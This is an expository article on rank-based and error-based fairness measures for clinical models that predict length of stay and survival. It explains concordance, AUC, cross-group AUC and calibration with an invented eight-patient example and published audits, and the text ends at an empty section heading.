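# Rank-based fairness measures for continuous clinical predictions: length of stay and survival

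## Predicting stays and survival, and what fairness between groups asks

Rank-based fairness measures are statistics for checking whether a prediction model puts patients in the right order equally well across groups. A *group* is a set of patients who share a protected attribute such as sex, ethnicity or type of insurance. The measures suit models that predict a quantity, which in hospitals is usually the number of days a patient will stay, the time until death or another event, or a grade of severity such as mild, moderate or severe. A patient's *score* is the number the model gives them.

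Research on fair prediction developed mostly around yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, where a fairness check can compare how often each group gets a yes. Length of stay doesn't divide naturally into yes and no, so many researchers choose a cutoff, such as 7 days. The size of any unfairness they find then depends on that cutoff. Rank-based measures don't need one because they compare patients in pairs.

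### How hospitals use the predictions

Much of the demand for these models comes from discharge and bed planning. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a model for a system of 48 hospitals that predicts each day how much longer each inpatient will stay, so that case managers can arrange follow-on care before the patient is ready to leave. The model explained about 40 to 60% of the variation in stays, depending on the kind of patient. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025) describes models that make a prediction at noon every day for adults in four Oxford teaching hospitals. Clinicians there recorded an estimated discharge date for fewer than 5% of admissions, and 54% of their estimates for emergency patients were too early.

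The exact number of days matters for planning beds. *Forecasting Surgical Bed Utilization* describes a system that combines predicted stays after surgery with the predicted number of operations to forecast how many beds surgical patients will fill. For forecasts more than two weeks ahead, the typical error (root mean square error) fell from 43 beds to 24. A model that predicted every stay to be two days too long would rank all the patients correctly but still give the planner a bad forecast.

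A queue, by contrast, depends only on how patients rank. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, give the example of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which doctors use to decide whom to refer first to a kidney specialist. Suppose the clinic has room for ten new patients this month and takes those with the ten highest scores. Doubling every score, or adding five points to each, would not change which ten it takes. Triage in an emergency department is similar, since staff grade patients by severity and see the most severe cases first.

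The order in which predictions rank patients can decide who is offered a donated liver. For about half of the donor livers in the UK, a computer estimates each waiting patient's chance of being alive in five years with that liver and without a transplant. The difference between the two is a score that measures the benefit of the transplant, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer, as the British Liver Trust explains. The calculation uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, whereas most countries rely on the MELD score, a simpler prediction of survival on the waiting list.

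These two predictions can put different patients first. Ranking by need favours the patient most likely to die while waiting, ranking by utility favours the one who would live longest after a transplant, and ranking by benefit favours the one who would gain the most extra life. A working group for NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the UK scheme, compared ways of offering livers and recommended ranking by benefit in 2014. A review of the scheme has since finished and is moving into implementation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*. A rank-based measure can show whether a model orders patients well by predicted benefit, but not whether benefit is the right basis for ordering them.

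### Three criteria, and why they conflict

Most measures of fairness between groups are versions of three criteria. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, state them in a form that covers continuous outcomes. Here Y is the outcome, S is the score and G is the group; ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "among patients with the same".

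- Independence, S ⊥ G: the scores have the same distribution in every group. The model predicts long stays for women as often as for men, whatever their actual stays.
- Separation, S ⊥ G | Y: among patients with the same outcome, the scores have the same distribution in every group. Women who stayed 8 days received the same spread of predictions as men who stayed 8 days.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ G | S: among patients with the same score, the outcomes have the same distribution in every group. Women with a prediction of 8 days go on to have the same spread of stays as men with that prediction. Calibration, the agreement between predictions and what happens to the patients who receive them, is a close relative.

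If the groups differ in their outcomes, a model can generally satisfy only one of the three criteria exactly. For example, if a model satisfies both independence and sufficiency, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and patients with the same score have the same distribution of stays in both groups. The overall distribution of stays must then also be the same in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that their outcomes differ.

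Separation means that the score gives no further information about a patient's group once we know the stay, and sufficiency means that the stay gives no further information once we know the score. If both hold, and any score can occur with any stay, then neither gives any information about the group, so again stays do not differ between the groups. This argument does not apply to a perfect model, because each of its scores occurs with only one stay.

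With a yes-or-no outcome, independence and separation can both hold only if the groups have the same outcome rates or the score is unrelated to the outcome. With an outcome that takes many values, such as length of stay, both can also hold if differences between the groups at some values happen to cancel differences at others exactly, but that would be a coincidence.

The discussion above concerns satisfying fairness criteria exactly. In *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, Hertweck and Räz (2021) measured how far a model falls short of each criterion, then trained models with a penalty on the shortfall. On three standard datasets, penalizing violations of independence also brought the models closer to separation, and penalizing violations of separation brought them closer to independence. The same did not hold for separation and sufficiency. So a hospital may be able to improve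 on two criteria at once, depending on which two it cares about.

Wang and colleagues choose separation for queues because they think people with similar medical need should have a similar chance of the right place in line, whereas independence would share places out evenly even if one group were much sicker. They also argue against relying on sufficiency, saying that a perfectly calibrated model can still rank patients in totally the wrong order. This is an overstatement, because patients with higher scores in a calibrated model have higher outcomes on average, so the ranking cannot be reversed. But a model that predicts the average stay for everyone is calibrated and doesn't rank anyone, so calibration alone won't ensure a good queue.

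Separation is easy to check for a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst counts the patients in each group who had a long stay and sees how many of them the model flagged. When stays are measured in days or fractions of days, few patients share exactly the same outcome, so the analyst has to estimate whole distributions of scores at every length of stay. A common shortcut is to compare averages, but Steinberg and colleagues point out that averages miss differences in spread. In one of their simulations, their measure of separation, which runs from 0 (fair) to 1, was 0.32 when the predictions were noisier for one group than for the other and roughly zero when the noise was the same for both.

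### Eight patients

The other shortcut is to divide the outcome into classes. The invented example below shows the effect, using the stays and predictions of eight patients, four in group A and four in group B.

| Patient | Actual stay (days) | Predicted stay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 4 |
| A2 | 4 | 6 |
| A3 | 7 | 9 |
| A4 | 12 | 13 |
| B1 | 3 | 2 |
| B2 | 5 | 3 |
| B3 | 8 | 5 |
| B4 | 10 | 8 |

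The model's predictions would serve a bed planner well, because they total 50 bed-days and the patients used 51. Suppose, though, that a social worker has time to help three patients with early discharge planning and chooses those with the longest predicted stays, A4, A3 and B4. The three longest actual stays belonged to A4, B4 and B3, so A3, who stayed 7 days, gets help instead of B3, who stayed 8.

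### What a cut-off does to the comparison

Hospital studies use many different cut-offs to separate long stays from short ones. *Explainable Admission-Level Predictive Modeling for Prolonged Hospital Stay in Elderly Populations* (2026) covers 120,354 admissions to a Colombian hospital and splits them at 7 days. A tutorial for FairMLHealth, a software library for checking healthcare models, splits intensive-care stays at their mean so that the usual fairness measures for yes-or-no outcomes apply. It first drops stays of 30 days or more, which lowers the mean and therefore the cut-off. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), a fairness study of intensive-care data, lists its task as predicting a stay of at least 7 days but then describes the label as a stay of more than 3 days.

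Wei and colleagues divide remaining length of stay into four classes, with different boundaries for planned and emergency admissions. A patient with 12 days left in hospital falls in the longest class after a planned admission but the second-longest after an emergency one. They chose quartiles because these keep the classes similar in size and match what planners mean by short, moderate and prolonged stays. But a fairness figure calculated from classes like these depends on the boundaries as well as on the model.

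In the example, a stay counts as long if it lasts at least as many days as the cut-off. The model flags a stay if its predicted length is at least the cut-off. The table gives the share of long stays that the model flags.

| Cut-off | Caught in A | Caught in B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 25 |
| 4 days | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 33 |
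| 7 days | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 50 |
| 10 days | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 100 |

Every row uses the same patients and predictions. An auditor who picked 3 days would report a moderate gap, and one who picked 10 would report that the model misses every long stay in group B. The results differ because a prediction that is too short counts as a miss only if the cut-off lies between the prediction and the actual stay. B3 stayed 8 days with a prediction of 5, so the model misses this patient at a cut-off of 7 but not at 4. The figures would still change with the cut-off if there were thousands of patients instead of eight, though more smoothly.

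Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness measures for clinical models, of which 33 need a cut-off, and they warn that the choice of cut-off is often arbitrary. But if a hospital offers a service to everyone with a predicted stay of 7 days or more, then 7 days is the right place to compare the groups. The tutorial's imagined service, early counselling for patients who face a long stay in intensive care, runs on small donations. If the money covers only some of the patients above the cut-off, staff will have to choose among them, and the order in which the model ranks them matters again.

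### Pairs, ties and AUC

Comparing patients two at a time removes the need for a cutoff. Two patients form a *comparable pair* if the data show which of them had the longer stay or, in survival data, the earlier event. The pair is *concordant* if the model orders it correctly by giving the longer stay the higher score. Survival models often score risk instead, in which case the patient who has the event first should get the higher score. Some survival pairs are not comparable because of censoring, which means that follow-up ended before the event.

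Therneau and Atkinson (2024), in *Concordance*, describe the resulting statistic as an experiment. Show a doctor or a model one pair of patients after another, ask each time which patient has the higher outcome, and count the correct answers. Pairs with equal outcomes stay out of the experiment, because they cannot tell a good judge from a bad one. If the judge cannot separate the two patients, a coin decides, so a tie in the scores counts as half a correct answer. With c concordant pairs, d pairs in the wrong order and t pairs with tied scores, the share of correct orderings is

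C = (c + t/2) / (c + d + t),

which estimates P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Yᵢ > Yⱼ), the probability that the patient with the higher outcome also has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. Therneau and Atkinson are unimpressed by anything up to 0.55, since some pairs are so obvious that a person with almost no medical knowledge could get them right and toss a coin for the rest.

Eight patients make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, all comparable because no two stays in the example are equal. In order from shortest to longest stay, the patients' predictions are 4, 2, 6, 3, 9, 5, 8 and 13. The model has a pair in the wrong order whenever a larger prediction comes before a smaller one. The 4 comes before 2 and 3, the 6 before 3 and 5, and the 9 before 5 and 8, which makes six wrong pairs. No predictions are tied, so the model orders the other 22 pairs correctly, or 79% of the 28.

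For a yes-or-no outcome, the same calculation gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the ranks leaves it unchanged, as Matos and colleagues note. They recommend comparing AUCs between groups but advise against most of the newer rank-based variants until those are better validated clinically.

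The AUC needs a yes-or-no outcome, so applying it to lengths of stay requires a cut-off on the stays, though not on the scores. A cut-off of 7 days splits the example into four long stays (at least 7 days) and four short ones, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to compare. The model orders 15 of them correctly. Its only mistake is to place A2, with a stay of 4 days and a prediction of 6, above B3, with a stay of 8 and a prediction of 5. The other five wrongly ordered pairs each contain two long stays or two short ones, so they are not counted, and the share of correct orderings rises from 79% to 94%.

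## Measures that do not use ranks: error, calibration and average score

A hospital can also check a model for fairness without ranking patients, by comparing how far its predictions are from the actual stays in each group. These measures are simpler than rank-based ones, and in the eight-patient example the hospital can use one of them to find a problem that it would miss by ranking the patients within each group.

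### Errors with and without their sign

Let Sᵢ be the predicted stay of patient i, Yᵢ the actual stay and nₐ the number of patients in group a. An auditor can average the errors in a group in several ways:

- Mean absolute error, MAE(a) = (1/nₐ) Σ |Sᵢ − Yᵢ|, is the average size of a miss in days.
- Mean squared error, MSE(a) = (1/nₐ) Σ (Sᵢ − Yᵢ)², gives extra weight to large misses.
- Mean signed error, ME(a) = (1/nₐ) Σ (Sᵢ − Yᵢ), is positive if the predictions are too long on average and negative if they are too short.

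The fairness measure is the difference between the groups.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (days) | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error (days²) | 3.25 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| Mean signed error (days) | +1.75 | −2.00 | 3.75 |

The mean absolute error differs by six hours between the groups, so an auditor who looked only at that measure would probably pass the model. The signed errors show that it predicts stays almost two days too long for group A and two days too short for group B. These errors nearly cancel across all eight patients, so the predicted total is still accurate enough for the bed planner.

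The mean squared error equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors. The first term makes up 3.06 of the mean squared error of 3.25 in group A, and 4.00 of 4.50 in group B. Almost all the squared error therefore comes from the shift in each group's predictions, but the mean squared error does not show that the shifts go in opposite directions.

The model orders every pair within each group correctly, so checking the ranking within groups would reveal no problem. The six pairs it misorders each contain one patient from each group, and in each pair the patient from group A has the shorter stay but the longer prediction. If the hospital subtracted each group's mean signed error from that group's predictions, only A3 and B3 would remain in the wrong order. The correction works because the errors within each group are all about the same size.

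### Two clinical audits

*Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* (Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) audited models that predict patients' disability a year after lower back surgery. Patients report their disability in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. The data came from a Norwegian registry and covered 18,377 operations for a slipped disc and 24,540 for a narrowed spinal canal. The mean absolute error was 11.32 points for slipped discs and 12.05 for narrowed canals, and errors hardly differed between the sexes.

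The signed errors did differ by native language. For patients whose first language was not Norwegian, the models overpredicted disability by an average of 1.9 points after surgery for a slipped disc and 4.3 points after surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. For native speakers, they underpredicted it by 1.3 and 0.3 points, respectively.

Joakimsen and colleagues nevertheless call the models fair, because every difference was smaller than the questionnaire's measurement error of about 6 points. This standard seems too lenient, because measurement error is noise in each patient's answers that mostly averages out over a group, while a bias in the group's average remains. The study counts surgery for a narrowed canal as a success if disability falls by at least 14 points, so a bias of 4.3 points could make a good candidate for surgery look doubtful. But the study reports the language gaps without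 confidence intervals, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, compared models that forecast the vital signs of intensive-care patients an hour ahead. They report the root mean squared error on rescaled vital signs. For the most accurate model, it was 0.083 for one sex and 0.081 for the other, and ranged from 0.076 to 0.088 across age groups. The largest gap was by severity of illness, with an error of 0.104 for the sickest patients, 1.27 times the overall figure. Part of this gap may arise because the vital signs of very ill patients are harder for any model to forecast, and a gap in error alone doesn't show whether the model is poor or the group is hard to predict.

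### A few long stays can decide the result

Lengths of stay are heavily skewed. In *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, the mean stay was 3.0 days and the standard deviation was 4.1 days. Since a stay can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a few stays were very long.

Suppose that A4 catches an infection and stays 40 days instead of 12, while the prediction remains 13. The mean absolute error in group A rises from 1.75 to 8.25 days, and this one patient accounts for 98% of the group's squared error. The mean signed error goes from +1.75 to −5.25 days, so the model now appears to underestimate stays in group A, although it overestimated the stays of three of the four patients.

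Rank-based measures would not change, because A4 already had the longest stay and the longest prediction. An auditor who prefers errors in days can also report the median signed error, which is +2 days in group A with or without the infection. One patient matters less in a real hospital, but a small minority group may contain only a few long stays.

### Calibration by group

A model is calibrated in group a if E(Y | S = s, G = a) = s for every score s. For example, patients in group a who are predicted to stay 8 days stay 8 days on average. Mean signed error is a crude check of calibration, because the errors can average zero even when the model underpredicts short stays and overpredicts long ones.

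A finer check sorts each group's patients into bins by predicted stay and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average stay. The expected calibration error summarizes the differences:

ECE(a) = Σₖ (nₐₖ / nₐ) × |average prediction in bin k − average stay in bin k|,

where nₐₖ is the number of patients from group a in bin k. With two bins per group, the shorter predictions in group A average 5 days against actual stays of 3, and the longer ones 11 against 9.5. In group B the averages are 2.5 against 4 and 6.5 against 9. The expected calibration error is therefore 1.75 days in A and 2.00 in B, the same as the mean absolute error, and again the opposite directions are lost. Matos and colleagues note that the measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike and depends on the choice of bins. They advise auditors to show a calibration plot for each group and to report a measure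 of discrimination, such as the AUC, alongside it.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* includes an audit of signed calibration gaps in a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive-care patients. The gap was +2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients and −3.0 points among 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. The researchers flagged both groups for recalibration before deployment.

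A model can be calibrated in both groups and still rank the patients in only one. Suppose it predicted every stay in group A exactly but predicted 6.5 days, the group's average, for everyone in group B. The mean signed error would be zero in both groups. The social worker's three places would go to A4, A3 and one patient from group B chosen by lot, although B3 and B4 both stayed longer than A3. The mean absolute error would reveal this problem because it would be 0 days in group A and 2.5 days in group B.

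### Distance between score distributions

To check separation, an auditor can take patients with the same outcome and measure how far apart the two groups' scores lie. A common choice is the earth mover's distance,

W(a, b | y) = ∫ |Fₐ(s | y) − F_b(s | y)| ds,

where Fₐ(s | y) is the share of patients in group a with outcome y who score s or less. It is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If the groups are the same size, the auditor can simply pair the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next, and average the differences.

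No two patients in the example had the same length of stay, so the outcomes must be grouped into bands. Among stays under 7 days, the predictions are 4 and 6 in group A and 2 and 3 in group B, a distance of 2.5 days. Among longer stays, they are 9 and 13 in group A and 5 and 8 in group B, a distance of 4.5 days. The measure detects the higher predictions for group A, but it reintroduces a cut-off, and moving that cut-off to 4 days changes the distances to 2 and 4 days.

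Matos and colleagues consider the measure sound in principle but hard to interpret and little tested empirically. They cite a study of cardiovascular risk prediction by Pfohl and colleagues, where a training method designed to equalize errors cut the distance between the sexes' scores from 0.0167 to 0.0059 among patients who developed the disease. A small distance is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every patient the same score would have a distance of zero.

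### Average scores in survival models

An auditor can also compare the groups' average scores without using the outcomes. In the example, the average prediction is 8.0 days in group A and 4.5 in group B, a gap of 3.5 days, while the actual averages are 6.25 and 6.5 days.

*Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models* (Keya, Islam and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to survival analysis. It focused on waiting lists for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2019 Maryland began ordering one such list by how soon a model predicted each person would enter a nursing home.

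They worked with the Cox model, the most widely used survival model. It describes a patient's hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it, as h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βᵀx). Here h₀ is a baseline shared by everyone, x lists the patient's characteristics and β holds their weights. The patient's score is r = exp(βᵀx), so a score of 2 means twice the baseline hazard at every moment. Keya and colleagues define three measures, each of which is zero for a fair model:

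- Group fairness is maxₐ |r̄ₐ − r̄|, the largest difference between a group's average score and the average for everyone.
- Intersectional fairness is the largest value of |log r̄ₛ − log r̄ₜ| between any two subgroups s and t, such as women over 65 and men of 65 or under.
- Individual fairness is Σ max(0, |rᵢ − rⱼ| − D(xᵢ, xⱼ)) over all pairs of patients, where D measures how different their characteristics are. Only pairs whose scores differ by more than D add to it.

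They then trained Cox models with a penalty on each measure. One dataset covered 7,874 people who were followed to see whether a blood test predicted death, and the groups were people over 65 and people of 65 or under. The penalty on group fairness cut the group fairness measure from 3.00 to 0.29. The concordance index (C-index), the share of comparable pairs in survival data that the model orders correctly, fell from 0.803 to 0.777.

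Older people die sooner on average, so a model that gives both age groups the same average risk misses a real difference between them. Hu and Chen (2022) make this objection in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* and argue for comparing the model's accuracy between age groups instead. They also point out that a modeller can make the group and individual measures look better by shrinking all the weights in β, which leaves the order of the patients unchanged. For example, if every older patient scores 16 and every younger one scores 1, halving the weights changes the scores to 4 and 1, which reduces the gap from 15 to 3.

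Hu and Chen (2024) explain in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Rahman and Purushotham (2022) revised the group and individual measures to account for observed survival times and censoring, and extended them beyond Cox models. Matos and colleagues advise against using either set of survival measures until researchers have validated them properly.

Average scores are most useful when the recorded outcomes are unfair. Matos and colleagues give the example of a US model that predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients historically had less access to care, their costs understated their needs, and so did the model's predictions. An audit that compared these predictions with actual costs could have missed the bias, because the costs were biased in the same way.

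### How the measures respond to a worse model

Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, tested which performance gaps between groups grow when a model serves one group badly. They took 29 survival datasets and damaged the data for one group, either by shuffling the characteristics of up to 90% of its patients or by removing more and more of them. At each step they trained a model and calculated the gap |L_A − L_D|, where L is a measure of performance and A and D are the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

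Gaps in the C-index and in two measures of overall accuracy, which reflect both ranking and calibration, grew steadily with both kinds of damage. The calibration measures were less consistent. One of them, which compares predicted and observed numbers of events, responded strongly to missing patients but only weakly to shuffling.

This test somewhat favours ranking measures, because shuffling destroys the information a model needs to put patients in order. It did not include a constant shift like the one in the eight-patient example, which a C-index computed within each group cannot detect. Sonabend and colleagues warn that ranking measures do not measure calibration.

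### What kinds of measure researchers have proposed

Matos and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to 2024, screened 820 records and found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies. They sort the measures by whether each one uses the actual outcomes, whether it needs a cut-off, and which aspect of performance it compares.

| Uses outcomes? | Needs a cut-off? | What it compares | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
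| No | No | Scores | 8 |
| No | Yes | Share of patients flagged | 7 |
| Yes | No | Discrimination | 12 |
| Yes | No | Calibration | 5 |
| Yes | No | Overall accuracy | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Error rates and summaries of them | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | Clinical utility | 1 |

Researchers designed only 19 of the 63 specifically for health care. The single measure of clinical utility, subgroup net benefit, asks whether acting on the predictions does each group more good than harm:

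net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, and prevalence is the share of the group with the outcome. The weight w is the odds at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 15% risk, w is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, so finding one true case counts as much as nearly six false alarms. In a study of diabetes risk that used this cut-off, adding ethnicity to the model raised the net benefit for Asian and Black participants. The formula needs a yes-or-no outcome, so a hospital applying it to length of stay would first have to decide what length of stay means a patient needs help.

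## Cross-group AUC: ranking patients on a yes-or-no outcome

An AUC calculated within each group compares women only with other women, for example, but patients from every group wait in the same queue. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-group AUC (xAUC) to measure how well a model orders pairs of patients from different groups. The xAUC requires a two-valued outcome, such as whether a patient stays in hospital for at least 7 days.

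### Definition and directional gap

Let S₁ᵃ be the score of a randomly chosen patient in group a who has the outcome, and S₀ᵇ the score of a randomly chosen patient in group b who does not. Then

xAUC(a, b) = P(S₁ᵃ > S₀ᵇ).

To estimate the cross-group AUC, an analyst pairs every patient in group a who has the outcome with every patient in group b who doesn't, then calculates the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher score. If a and b are the same group, this is the ordinary AUC within that group.

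In the eight-patient example, with a stay of 7 days or more as the outcome, the long stays in group A have predictions of 9 and 13 and the short stays in group B have predictions of 2 and 3. The model orders all four pairs correctly, so xAUC(A, B) is 1. In the other direction, the long stays in group B have predictions of 5 and 8 and the short stays in group A have predictions of 4 and 6. The 5 falls below the 6, so the model orders three of the four pairs correctly and xAUC(B, A) is 0.75. The directional gap is

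ΔxAUC = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A) = 0.25.

This gap favours group A if patients with high scores get help with discharge, but it would disadvantage group A if a high score led to something unwelcome, such as a refusal of elective surgery.

The two xAUCs matter as well as the gap between them, because a model that scores patients at random has an xAUC of 0.5 in both directions and therefore no gap. A model that ranked every patient in group A above every patient in group B would have xAUCs of 1 and 0, the largest possible gap, however well it ordered the patients within each group.

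Kallus and Zhou also define a curve, the xROC, whose area is the xAUC. For each cut-off on the score, it plots the share of group a patients with the outcome who score above the cut-off against the share of group b patients without the outcome who score above it. For long stays in B and short stays in A, lowering the cut-off passes B4 (8), A2 (6), B3 (5) and then A1 (4). The curve rises to 0.5, moves right to 0.5, rises to 1 and moves right to 1, so its area is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Two curves with the same area can differ at the left-hand end, where the cut-off is high, and this is the relevant part for a hospital that can help only a few patients.

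An analyst can also trace the errors to individual patients. Kallus and Zhou suggest calculating, for each patient without the outcome, the share of patients with the outcome in the other group who score higher. This share is 1 for A1 and 0.5 for A2, so all of the error in this direction comes from A2. The two shares again average 0.75.

### The overall AUC is a weighted average

The AUC for all patients combines the within-group and cross-group figures. The proof only requires counting pairs. Suppose n₁ patients have the outcome and n₀ do not, of whom n₁ᵃ and n₀ᵃ are in group a. There are n₁ × n₀ pairs to compare, and each falls into one block according to the groups of its two members. The block for (a, b) contains n₁ᵃ × n₀ᵇ pairs, and the model orders a share xAUC(a, b) of them correctly. Adding up the correct pairs and dividing by the total gives

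AUC = Σₐ Σ_b (n₁ᵃ/n₁) × (n₀ᵇ/n₀) × xAUC(a, b),

where the terms with a = b are the within-group AUCs. The example has four blocks of four pairs.

| | Short stay in A | Short stay in B |
|---|---|---|
| Long stay in A | 4 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |
| Long stay in B | 3 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |

The total is 15 of 16, or 0.94, as before.

Because of the weights, a model can have a good overall AUC and still rank a minority poorly. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the patients with the outcome and 10% of those without it. Pairs of a minority patient with the outcome and a majority patient without it are only 9% of all pairs. If the model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the overall AUC would fall by less than 0.02. The AUC within the minority wouldn't change, even though 90% of the comparisons that determine how minority patients with the outcome rank are with majority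 patients.

Kallus and Zhou's balanced variants compare one group's patients with everyone:

- xAUC₁(a) = P(S₁ᵃ > S₀) takes the patients in group a who have the outcome and compares them with all patients who do not.
- xAUC₀(a) = P(S₁ > S₀ᵃ) takes the patients in group a who do not have the outcome and compares them with all patients who do.

These are the row and column totals of the table. For long stays, xAUC₁ is 8/8 in group A and 7/8 in group B. For short stays, xAUC₀ is 7/8 in A and 8/8 in B. So the model sometimes ranks long-stay patients in B too low and short-stay patients in A too high. The balanced gap is 0.125, half the directional gap, because the balanced variants also count pairs within each group, where the model made no mistakes. In 2019, Beutel and colleagues proposed the same comparison as xAUC₁ for recommendation systems, under the name pairwise ranking fairness.

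### Equal AUCs within groups, unequal AUCs between them

If the scores follow normal distributions, the xAUC has a simple formula. Let the scores of patients in group a with outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no) have mean μₐᵧ and variance σ²ₐᵧ. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference between their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The xAUC is the probability that S₁ᵃ − S₀ᵇ is above zero, so

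xAUC(a, b) = Φ( (μₐ₁ − μ_b₀) / √(σ²ₐ₁ + σ²_b₀) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a model scores the risk of a long stay from 0 to 100. In group A, the average score is 60 for patients with long stays and 50 for patients with short ones. In group B, the averages are 5 points lower, at 55 and 45. The standard deviation is 7.5 points throughout. Average scores for long and short stays differ by 10 points in each group, so both within-group AUCs are Φ(10/10.6) = 0.83. Between the groups, long-stay patients in A score on average 60 − 45 = 15 points higher than short-stay patients in B, but long-stay patients in B score only 55 − 50 = 5 points higher than short-stay patients in A.

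The two xAUCs can also differ when both groups have the same average scores. Suppose scores average 60 for long stays and 50 for short stays in both groups. In group A, the standard deviation is 5 points for long stays and 10 for short stays. In group B, it is 10 for long stays and 5 for short stays. Each within-group AUC then compares one wide distribution with one narrow one. But xAUC(A, B) compares two narrow distributions, which overlap little, while xAUC(B, A) compares two wide ones, which overlap more.

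| | AUC within A | AUC within B | xAUC(A, B) | xAUC(B, A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in B 5 points lower | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Same averages, different spreads | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

An auditor who compared only the within-group AUCs would find no difference in either case. Recalibrating the average score in group B would remove the gap in the top row but not in the bottom row.

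### The first audits

Kallus and Zhou's best-known audit uses data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool's error rates differed by race, and the company behind it replied that its AUC was about the same for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the COMPAS data, which cover 6,167 people, and tested it on a held-out 30%. They defined the positive outcome as not reoffending within two years, so a high score is good for the defendant, and the negative outcome as violent reoffending.

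The model ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who did in 81.3% of pairs, but it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did in 60.4%. These xAUCs suggest that the model was worse for Black defendants, although its within-group AUC was slightly higher for them (0.737, compared with 0.701 for white defendants).

Anyone who compares these figures with another audit needs to know which outcome counts as positive. If Kallus and Zhou had made reoffending the positive outcome and reversed the scores, 0.604 would have been xAUC(white, Black) instead of xAUC(Black, white).

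They also audited a heart disease model with data on 4,658 people from the Framingham study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. The positive outcome was developing coronary heart disease within ten years. The within-group AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. But men who developed the disease scored above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it scored above men who did not in only 73.7%. If a clinic offered preventive care in order of score, women who needed it would be more likely than men who needed it to wait behind someone of the other sex who didn't.

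The two xAUCs use entirely different patients, so for a given model their sampling errors are independent. The standard errors that Kallus and Zhou report give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.01 to 0.10 for the Framingham gap of 0.058 and about 0.15 to 0.27 for the COMPAS gap of 0.209. The gaps were similar when they used RankBoost, an algorithm that learns from pairs directly, so they are not specific to logistic regression. The COMPAS model was also calibrated within each race. Kallus and Zhou caution that it is harder to judge whether a gap is unfair when the outcome is more common in one group.

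### More than two groups

With k groups there are k² AUCs, of which k are within-group. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) calculated them for PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease, in 166,088 US patients. They point out that even three racial groups produce nine values, which makes models hard to compare.

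One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare each group with all the others combined. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) do this in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, using two figures per group, one for its patients with the outcome and one for its patients without it. Unlike the balanced variants, these figures exclude pairs within the group. But combining the other groups can hide a problem if a group is ranked too low against one of them and too high against another.

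*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead reports the largest gap between any two groups. It also shows that it may be impossible to order the groups from most to least favoured. In an example with three groups, a random member of the first usually scores above a random member of the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. The example uses only scores, not outcomes.

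### Audits of hospital models

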